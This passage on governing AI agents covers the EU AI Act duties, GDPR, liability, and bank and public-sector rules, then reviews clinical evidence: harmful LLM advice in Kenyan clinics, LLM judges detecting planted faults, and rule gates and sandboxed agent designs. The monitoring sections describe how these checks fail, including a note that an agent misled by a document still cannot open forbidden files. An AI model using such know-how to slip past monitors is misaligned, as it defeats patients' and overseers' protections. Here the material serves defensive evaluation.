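An institution that breaks a binding law can face a fine, an order to stop or a claim for damages. A supervisory expectation describes how a regulator will judge the firms it oversees. A bank may depart from such an expectation but will have to justify doing so. There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, though a court might use the guidance as evidence of what a careful institution would have done.

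| Instrument | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Applies in part; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Interpretation, not binding | Draft published in May 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding | Applies |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Binding, through national laws | Covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 |
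| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding on EU financial firms | Applies |
| UK model risk principles (SS1/23) | Supervisory expectation | In effect since May 2024 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Updated on 20 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Published in 2023 |

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has one. NIST's framework groups similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both help an institution organise itself, but following them does not show that a particular discharge system is safe.

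Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act either. Only European harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

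### When the AI Act's duties start

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. Preparing discharge papers isn't listed in Annex III, so the status of the hospital's system depends mainly on whether the medication agent counts as a medical device.

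The current dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
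| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Older publications often give the original date for the high-risk duties. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, state that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of whether the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay.

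A high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A private hospital probably couldn't rely on this exemption for long, because its agents' models, skills and instructions change constantly and the amendment doesn't specify which of those changes are significant.

Some duties already apply to systems that aren't high-risk. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an organisation has a provider's transparency duties if it puts its own brand on a chatbot. If patients can reply to the booking agent's messages, the hospital must make clear that they are dealing with an AI system. The training duty became weaker in July, and institutions must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

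### Logging, oversight and the deployer's duties

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and releases it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 12 and 14 set requirements for the system, so the provider is mainly responsible for meeting them. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, so a log that records tool calls but not handoffs between agents might comply. The hospital in the previous chapter couldn't use such a log to trace how apixaban came to be missing from the letter.

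Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how unevenly the Act divides this work, arguing that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a vendor can warn doctors against trusting the medication agent too much, but it can't give them more time than the minute they have for each list.

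The official text of the deployer's duties is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The hospital would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
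- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system on them at work

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Nobody can be certain that the patient had a stroke because the letter omitted apixaban, but the hospital shouldn't wait for certainty before informing them. Providers must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after they learn of the incident. A hospital that builds its own system would have to meet that deadline itself.

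Article 26 sets a minimum retention period of six months, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. A patient may sue years after going home, so a hospital that deletes everything after six months could comply with Article 26 and still have no evidence to defend itself.

### Several agents that produce one decision

Suppose a bank uses four agents to handle loan applications. One collects documents, another extracts the applicant's income, a third calculates a credit score and the last drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems whose uses are listed as high-risk, including those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Taken alone, the agent that collects documents might qualify.

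The Commission's draft guidelines would prevent the bank from splitting the system up like this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft treats several AI systems as one when they together materially influence a decision about a person, and that this includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, the aim is to stop organisations from avoiding the rules through the way they design their systems. The loan officer's involvement doesn't change the classification either, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

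BSA, a software industry association, disputes part of this in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It objects that a company that develops a low-risk tool could acquire the duties for high-risk systems because a customer built the tool into something else. It also considers terms such as "material influence" too vague to apply. The first objection has some merit for a vendor that sells document software and can't see what its customers do with it, but little for the bank, which chose all four agents and knows what they are for.

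The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, it makes sense for an institution to classify the whole workflow, since it also has to test the workflow as a whole.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

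A provider of a high-risk system has much more to do than a deployer. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before release. A hospital that develops such a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways in which an institution that buys a system can also become one:

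| What the institution does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital rebrands a medication system it bought |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk | The hospital removes the approval step, so that lists go straight into the record |
| Gives another system a high-risk purpose | A bank loads a credit-scoring skill into a general office assistant |

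The third is the easiest to do by accident, because a skill can be a page of ordinary prose that an employee writes in an afternoon.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the original vendor will have to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty won't apply if the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a clause could have all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. The clause may not fully protect the vendor, though. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor can't avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them.

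The rules are unclear about smaller changes. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Letting an agent prescribe probably qualifies, and correcting a drug code in a skill probably doesn't. Many updates are harder to classify, such as the rule for removing finished antibiotics in the chapter on skills. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act. Until it publishes them, the hospital can add a step to its admission process to record whether each update changes the system's purpose or affects compliance, and why.

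### Automated decisions and purpose limits

Institutions that comply with the AI Act must still comply with data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter conditions for health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

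A doctor's approval takes the medication list outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A rejection rate near zero would weaken the hospital's claim that its doctors meaningfully review the lists, especially if its planted-error tests show that they miss many mistakes.

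The institution may also be making its decision earlier in the chain than it thinks. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In the bank's system, the third agent's score might be the decision, even though a loan officer signs the recommendation. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. With several agents, the bank can't give that explanation unless its records connect the score to the documents and rules used to produce it.

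Purpose limitation requires an institution to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose the booking agent notes which patients miss appointments in order to send them reminders. Later, the hospital lets another agent use these notes to decide who gets the earliest slots. An ordinary access check would allow this because both agents have permission to read the notes, but the purpose has changed. The hospital can store a permitted purpose with each memory and have the policy gate compare it with the purpose of the run.

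This works only if the stated purposes are narrow. In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that organisations may accommodate open-ended tasks by defining purposes too broadly. Almost any request would fit the purpose "supporting patient care", whereas "sending appointment reminders" is narrow enough that some requests could be blocked.

The July amendment to the AI Act also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards. A hospital could use such data to check whether its agents make more mistakes for some groups of patients.

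### Civil liability

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), introduced in the first chapter, is an early example of how ordinary law can handle an AI system's mistake. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one page against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

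The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit the case of the missing apixaban quite well. The hospital's record contained the correct list, but the family doctor relied on the letter.

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems, that cause death, injury, or damage to private property or data, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A chain of several agents could easily be that complex, and a manufacturer without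 good records will find it hard to rebut the presumption.

The directive can apply to a hospital as well as its vendors. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and someone who substantially modifies another company's product can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and it is debatable whether a public hospital that builds software for its own patients meets that test.

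If the directive doesn't apply, the patient can still sue for negligence under national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for separate EU rules on fault-based claims about AI, so the standard of proof will vary between countries.

### What vendor contracts can and cannot do

A contract can determine who pays in the end. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient €500,000 because of a fault in a vendor's model, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are €100,000. The hospital can recover €100,000 from the vendor and bears the other €400,000 itself. If the vendor is bankrupt, the hospital may recover nothing.

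The directive prohibits manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, so a contract between the hospital and its vendor can't take away the patient's claim. An institution also can't use a contract to give up its regulatory duties, with a small exception. According to the Commission's draft, when an institution puts its own name on a high-risk system, the parties may agree to divide the provider's obligations differently. The draft doesn't mention this option for an institution that modifies a system or changes its purpose.

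Contracts are more useful for obtaining the information an institution needs to meet its duties. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and components on the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. Once these rules apply, breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

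For the discharge system, the contract should give the hospital advance notice of model changes, access to the vendor's logs, and help with investigations. It should also let the hospital keep using the old version while it tests a new one. Article 26 requires a deployer to keep logs only if they are under its control, so without the clause on log access, the evidence for half the run might disappear without anyone breaking the rule.

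### Singapore's framework

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement in January, describes it as a living document, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records the update of 20 May. It has four parts:

| Part | What it could mean for the discharge system |
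|---|---|
| Assess and limit the risks in advance | The booking agent can't read diagnoses, and no agent can prescribe |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | A named doctor approves each medication list |
| Use technical controls throughout the agent's life | The hospital tests the whole system, and agents can reach only approved services |
| Enable users to act responsibly | Doctors learn how the agents fail, and patients know when they are dealing with one |

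The framework's case study of Dayos, described in the chapter on human review, illustrates the first two parts. Keeping the IT support agent away from the most sensitive requests limits the risk in advance, and requiring an engineer's approval for others means a person who understands the change has to accept it.

Singapore's framework is easier to apply to agents than the AI Act, which says little about them specifically. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe what assessment bodies are qualified to assess, but doesn't create separate duties for such systems. However, an institution can adopt Singapore's framework selectively and face no penalty under it.

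### Banks

Banks had rules for unreliable models long before language models appeared. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the larger banks covered by its supervisory statement SS1/23 to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them. Many banks also use three lines of defence. The business unit that uses a model manages its risks, a separate risk department challenges that work, and internal audit checks both.

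The inventory should probably list the loan system's whole workflow as one entry, linked to entries for its models, skills and data. The four agents may share one language model, so a single entry for that model would hide its four different uses, while a separate entry for each agent would hide the handoffs between them. The validators should test the workflow as well as its parts, and they need the power to delay a release.

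In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial firms, and the draft expressly covers agents. It proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply controls in proportion to each use's impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Under that approach, if the bank removes the loan officer, it should review the loan system's rating even if the software stays the same.

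Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a bank that complies with financial rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the article's monitoring duty, and it keeps its logs with its other regulatory documents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) leaves a financial firm fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology from vendors, and requires the firm to keep a register of those contracts.

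### Public bodies

A public body has to act within the powers that the law gives it, and it usually has to give reasons for a decision, keep records and allow an appeal. A bank, by contrast, can turn down a customer for commercial reasons. Suppose a housing agency uses AI agents to assess benefit claims, and the system refuses a claim because it can't match a payslip to the applicant. The letter-writing agent, which receives only "not eligible", writes that the applicant earns too much. The letter sounds reasonable but gives a false reason, so the applicant will waste the appeal arguing about income.

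The agency should therefore generate the reasons from the recorded facts and the rule it applied, instead of asking a model to explain the result afterwards. The appeal should go to a person who can see the original documents, because another copy of the same agents would probably repeat the mistake.

The AI Act will add duties for public bodies when its high-risk rules start to apply. They won't be able to use a high-risk system that must be registered in the EU's database but isn't. Before using a high-risk system for a listed purpose, such as benefits decisions, they will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and they can reuse the relevant parts of their data protection assessment. People affected by certain high-risk decisions will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. In Canada, the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to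 publish an impact assessment, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. It also covers systems that only support a human decision-maker, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a human approval step.

The ICO's report on agents applies to public bodies as well as companies. It makes clear that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents, but it sets out early thinking rather than a detailed standard for how a public agency should supervise its AI agents.

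### Evidence that the duties are met

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that teams often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The evidence should instead identify the reviewer and state what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and whom they contact next. It should also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many firms also have a retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system.

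| Duty | Evidence | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | A complete run that staff can retrieve, and a retention rule that names the system | Which fields a log of several agents needs |
| Provide human oversight | Named reviewers, their training and powers, and planted-error results | How poor review can be before it no longer counts |
| Report incidents | Dated notices to the provider and authority, and any order to suspend the system | How strong a suspected causal link must be before a deployer reports |
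| Meet a provider's duties when they apply | A dated decision on the effect of each change | Whether a new skill is a substantial modification |
| Respect data protection law | A purpose for each data source and memory, and records of contested decisions | Which agent's output is the decision |
| Answer product liability claims | Saved configurations, test results and readable records of runs | Whether a public hospital's own system is a commercial product |
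| Manage model risk in a bank | An inventory entry for the workflow, and an independent validation report | Whether the "model" is the language model, the agent or the workflow |
| Justify a public decision | Reasons linked to recorded facts and rules, and the outcomes of appeals | How much of the agents' work an applicant may see |

An institution can find gaps in this evidence before a regulator does. The hospital could pick a discharge from seven months ago and ask someone who didn't build the system to find the log, the name of the doctor who approved the discharge, the skill versions and the vendor's notices within a day. If the vendor deleted its part of the log after six months, the hospital still has time to change the contract.

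## Running agent systems in healthcare

A hospital can have all the documents a regulator requires and still run a system that harms patients. Evidence on whether agents are safe in clinical work is limited. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found the research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition of an agent, and only 12 of its 58 sources evaluated systems that clearly met it.

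### What makes clinical use different

Confusing two patients can harm both, because one gets the other's treatment and the other may go without. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites an experiment by Klang and colleagues, separate from the Mount Sinai workload study, in which six language models made 1.2 million calls to record-system tools. The models often failed to notice that patient identities didn't match. In the discharge system, the record-reading agent might open the record of another patient with the same surname, and every later agent would then work from the wrong facts, even if it did its own task carefully.

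Leaving something out can be as harmful as adding something wrong. NOHARM, a benchmark of harm from AI medical advice, tested 31 language models. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers 4,249 management decisions and that the potential for severe harm reached 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors. These figures measure potential harm, not actual injuries to patients. They are still a warning for the discharge system, because a doctor reading a letter that omits apixaban sees nothing wrong on the page.

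Some information also needs an urgent response. Suppose a patient answers an appointment message with "I can't come on Tuesday, my chest has felt tight since yesterday." A booking agent could complete its task by offering Thursday and miss a possible heart attack. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that language models don't become cautious enough when information is missing. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the history to 20% of its content. The share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Their argument concerns AI that assesses new patients on its own, which is riskier than preparing discharge papers, but patients' replies create the same problem on a smaller scale.

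Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't hand their professional duties to an agent. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people working with AI tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got the credit for successes. Other people also act on medical records. A family doctor or another hospital may rely on a discharge letter for years without seeing the drug chart behind it.

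### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

The most useful evidence from live care concerns a single language model, not a team of agents. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. Staff could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o and were free to ignore it. Between July and September 2024, they asked for advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records in which staff had asked for the most detailed kind of advice.

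| What the reviewers found | Encounters | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The advice fully or mostly followed local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| The clinician changed nothing because of the advice | 917 | 62% |
| The advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes | 118 | 8.0% |

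Clinicians adopted harmful advice, fully or partly, in 58% of the cases where they received it. The commonly quoted 59% comes from adding two rounded percentages. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug, in 54 cases, followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis, in 37.

Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but with only 67 cases, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%. The tool may have done more good than harm, since reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes. The study can't show whether it did, because it had no comparison group and counted small and fatal risks equally.

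Some of the errors involved local usage and conditions. GPT-4o read "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A hospital can reduce such errors by putting its own abbreviations and normal ranges in the knowledge base.

The adoption rate is the most important result for the discharge system. If five of the day's 200 draft lists contained something harmful, and doctors accepted harmful drafts as often as the Kenyan clinicians did, about three of the five would reach patients. Doctors reviewing discharges might do better, because they would have the drug chart and a warning on the screen, but the hospital has to measure whether they do.

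### Whether several agents give safer advice

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stroke study that used three agents in sequence. The first summarised the case, the second worked through four diagnostic steps developed with specialists, and the third chose one of four options, such as a clot-dissolving drug. The researchers tested several models on past cases from two Chinese hospitals and on published case reports.

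On average, the multi-agent design cut the share of cases with a hallucination (a false or invented statement) from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. The single models had to answer in free text with no list of options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several agents. The guideline steps and fixed choices may account for much of the improvement.

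Yan and colleagues also randomly assigned 161 new patients' cases to doctors with or without AI support. The 12 doctors chose the correct treatment in 88.6% of cases with support and 73.1% without it. Junior doctors from other specialties improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. The study counted a choice as correct if it matched the decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team, and it did not measure patients' recovery.

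Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested panels of four models on 100 invented eye cases. Each model answered alone, then ranked all four anonymous answers, and one of the models wrote a final answer. A panel of leading commercial models gave potentially harmful answers in 10.0% of cases, compared with an average of 22.5% for its members. Panels of cheaper and open models improved too. Having each model answer before it saw the others' answers may have helped avoid the false consensus described in the chapter on design. However, another language model judged whether answers were potentially harmful, and each case took nine model calls instead of one.

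Results are less impressive for general-purpose agents. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested one, OpenManus, in simulated conversations with patients. Its best version diagnosed 60.3% of one set of cases correctly, compared with 51.4% for the model it was built on. The difference was not statistically significant, and the agents used more than ten times as many tokens. This gives hospitals a reason to copy the stroke system's fixed steps and limited choices before adding more agents.

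### Whether LLM judges catch unsafe clinical actions

If doctors miss harmful advice, an LLM judge might catch some of it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this in November 2026 with a simulated record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate fault, such as a skipped blood test or a dose ten times too high. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The main measure was:

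discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything therefore scores zero. The scores depended heavily on what the judges could see:

| What the judge saw | Score when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Score when the fault changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
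| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer were useless. Showing judges the record system's responses reduced false alarms the most, because judges could check the agent's statements against them. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made judges worse at noticing misreported values. These results support showing the discharge system's judge the drug chart and suggest that the hospital can leave out the medication agent's explanation.

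Ghafouri also compared the judges with ordinary software that checked each run against fixed rules:

| Fault | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never done | 100% | 90% |
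| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted faults. That figure is probably too optimistic for a hospital. Several of the faults broke exactly what the rules checked. Ghafouri also chose only correct runs that had already passed the rules, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the rules raise false alarms. The simulated tasks were short, each faulty run had only one fault, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings.

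Medical training didn't make MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, a better judge. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. In nine of 40 sampled runs that judges had called safe, they had written in their explanations that a reported value contradicted the record.

If 1% of runs were faulty, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false alarms. Ghafouri also cites research in which judges of AI-written clinical notes did little better than chance at spotting omissions. The hospital should therefore use ordinary software to find drugs missing from a letter, and reserve the judge for problems that a rule can't describe.

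### What fixed rules can and cannot stop

Wu and colleagues went further and used fixed rules to stop unsafe advice before it reached anyone. Their software has five gates:

| Gate | What it checks | A comparable check on discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output has all the required fields | The draft list gives a dose and status for each drug |
| Authority | The advice stays within the agent's permitted role | A message to a patient doesn't change a dose |
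| Completeness | The agent doesn't act on missing or contradictory information | No dose goes forward without the kidney result it depends on |
| Tool use | The patient's identifier is the same in every tool call, and treatment advice has a source | Every agent opens the record named at the start of the run |
| Consistency | Removing information doesn't make the advice more specific | Deleting a test result doesn't produce a more definite recommendation |

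After most violations, the model gets up to two attempts to repair its output. A wrong-patient call is blocked at once, with no second attempt. The consistency gate needs two versions of a case, so a hospital would use it mainly in testing. None of the gates can catch the mistake if a nurse starts the run for the wrong patient, since every identifier would match.

The researchers tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one derived from hospital records. Here are the results for three of the models on the synthetic set, with the version of the software that guides repairs most closely:

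| Model | Broke a rule without the software | With the software and a clinician to take blocked cases | With the software but no clinician | Outputs delivered without a clinician's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |

All three look safe when a clinician is available, but they differ in how much work they create for clinicians. At these rates, a system producing 200 outputs a day would refer about three cases to clinicians with Sonnet and 97 with Qwen. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so an ordinary ward would probably see fewer referrals.

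The low percentages are also less impressive than they seem, because the study counts violations of the same rules that the software enforces. A better test is whether a doctor considers the delivered advice safe. An emergency physician reviewed 30 outputs that the software had allowed, all from a larger Llama model, and rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. With one reviewer and 30 cases, the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%, and even 7% is too high for a medication list that nobody reads.

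### An operating system for hospital agents

In *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (March 2026), Yang, Qiu and colleagues propose an "Agentic Operating System for Hospital" that builds limits into the computer system instead of relying on models to follow instructions. It has four main parts that matter for accountability.

Each agent runs in isolation, under its own Linux user account. The operating system controls which files the agent can read and write, so an agent misled by a document still can't open a forbidden file. In the discharge system, the medication agent could write to a page of drafts but not to the patient's medication list.

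Agents act only through a library of skills that the hospital has audited. A skill can reach the laboratory or pharmacy system through a narrow, approved connection, but it can't contact outside websites. Agents may combine skills in new ways to handle unusual cases, but this weakens the audit, because a sequence of approved skills can still be harmful.

Agents communicate through a shared document and never send one another messages. The record-reading agent would write its summary as a page in the document, and the system would notify the medication agent that the page had changed. Everyone can later read exactly what passed between them. However, the page would be just as misleading as a message if it failed to mention that the blood thinner had been stopped.

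Finally, an event log records each change to a document, and its entries can't be edited. Each entry gives the document, the page, the role of the agent that wrote it and a version number. An investigator could reconstruct the order of events, but the entries don't include the model version, the skill version or the doctor who approved a change. The hospital would have to add these to get the audit record described earlier.

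The design also has an unusual memory. Agents read short descriptions of each group of documents, written by a language model, and open the groups that seem relevant. If the notes from day three are described as "routine observations", the record-reading agent may never open the note about stopping the drug. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions can be wrong or out of date.

The paper illustrates the design with scenarios such as emergency triage and follow-up after discharge, but reports no experiment with agents, staff or patients. It also leaves open how to handle two agents writing to a document at once, and how to keep the documents synchronised with a hospital's existing record system. The second gap is serious, since a doctor might update the official record while the agents work from an old copy. The paper's closing ambition, "making unsafe behaviour structurally impossible",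 goes too far. File permissions can prevent an agent from opening a forbidden record, but the agent could still write the wrong dose in a permitted one.

### A catalogue of roles and risk levels

*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) begins with a catalogue of five roles for agents: answering questions, coordinating workflows, reconciling records, auditing activity and supporting decisions. For example, the discharge orchestrator coordinates a workflow, and the medication agent supports a decision.

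Each task also gets one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or safety-critical. The top two always require human oversight, and software checks the level before an agent can see patient data or act. In the paper's examples, billing reconciliation is medium risk and checking a critical medication is safety-critical.

This complements the operating-system design, which controls what agents can access but does less to determine which decisions need a person. A hospital could use Linux accounts to block the medication agent's access to the final list, and a risk level to require a doctor's approval for each draft. But risk levels that depend only on the task and department can be too crude. Two medication lists from the same ward would get the same level even if only one contradicted the drug chart, so the hospital should let the contents of a case raise its level.

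Dhar and colleagues, who work for the technology company Instil-it, used artificial patient records. Such records can show whether the software assigns a risk level as intended, but not whether the extra oversight prevents injuries.

### How a hospital can govern its agents

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, released a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its principle that such agents need supporting evidence and must maintain high-quality performance. The framework includes four questions about what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. These questions are a sensible basis for a hospital's inventory of its agents.

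The inventory entry for the medication agent might record that the agent drafts discharge lists for adults on general wards and may not prescribe. It might also record that the lead discharge pharmacist owns the agent's medication skill and that the system owner is accountable for the whole workflow. The entry should link to the test results and give a date for the next review. If the children's ward wants to use the agent, staff can see from the entry that nobody has approved or tested it there.

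An inventory should also record actual use. By September 2024, staff were using the Penda tool in 80.6% of consultations at one clinic and 40.7% at another. A hospital that saw such a gap should ask whether one ward distrusts the system or another relies on it too much.

Penda's experience also supports having independent clinicians review finished cases. Physician reviewers found harmful recommendations in 67 patients' final notes. If Penda had looked only at how often staff accepted the advice, it would have counted those cases as successes.

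The hospital also needs clear triggers for passing a case to a person. These would suit the discharge system, and the first three adapt rules from Wu and colleagues:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient identifier doesn't match the run | Software stops the run, and a nurse confirms the patient's identity |
| Two sources disagree about a drug | A doctor sees both sources before the list goes further |
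| A result needed for a dose is missing | The agent leaves the dose blank and asks for the result |
| A patient's reply contains anything except a choice of appointment | A nurse reads the whole message promptly |
| Nobody responds by the deadline | Software alerts a named substitute |

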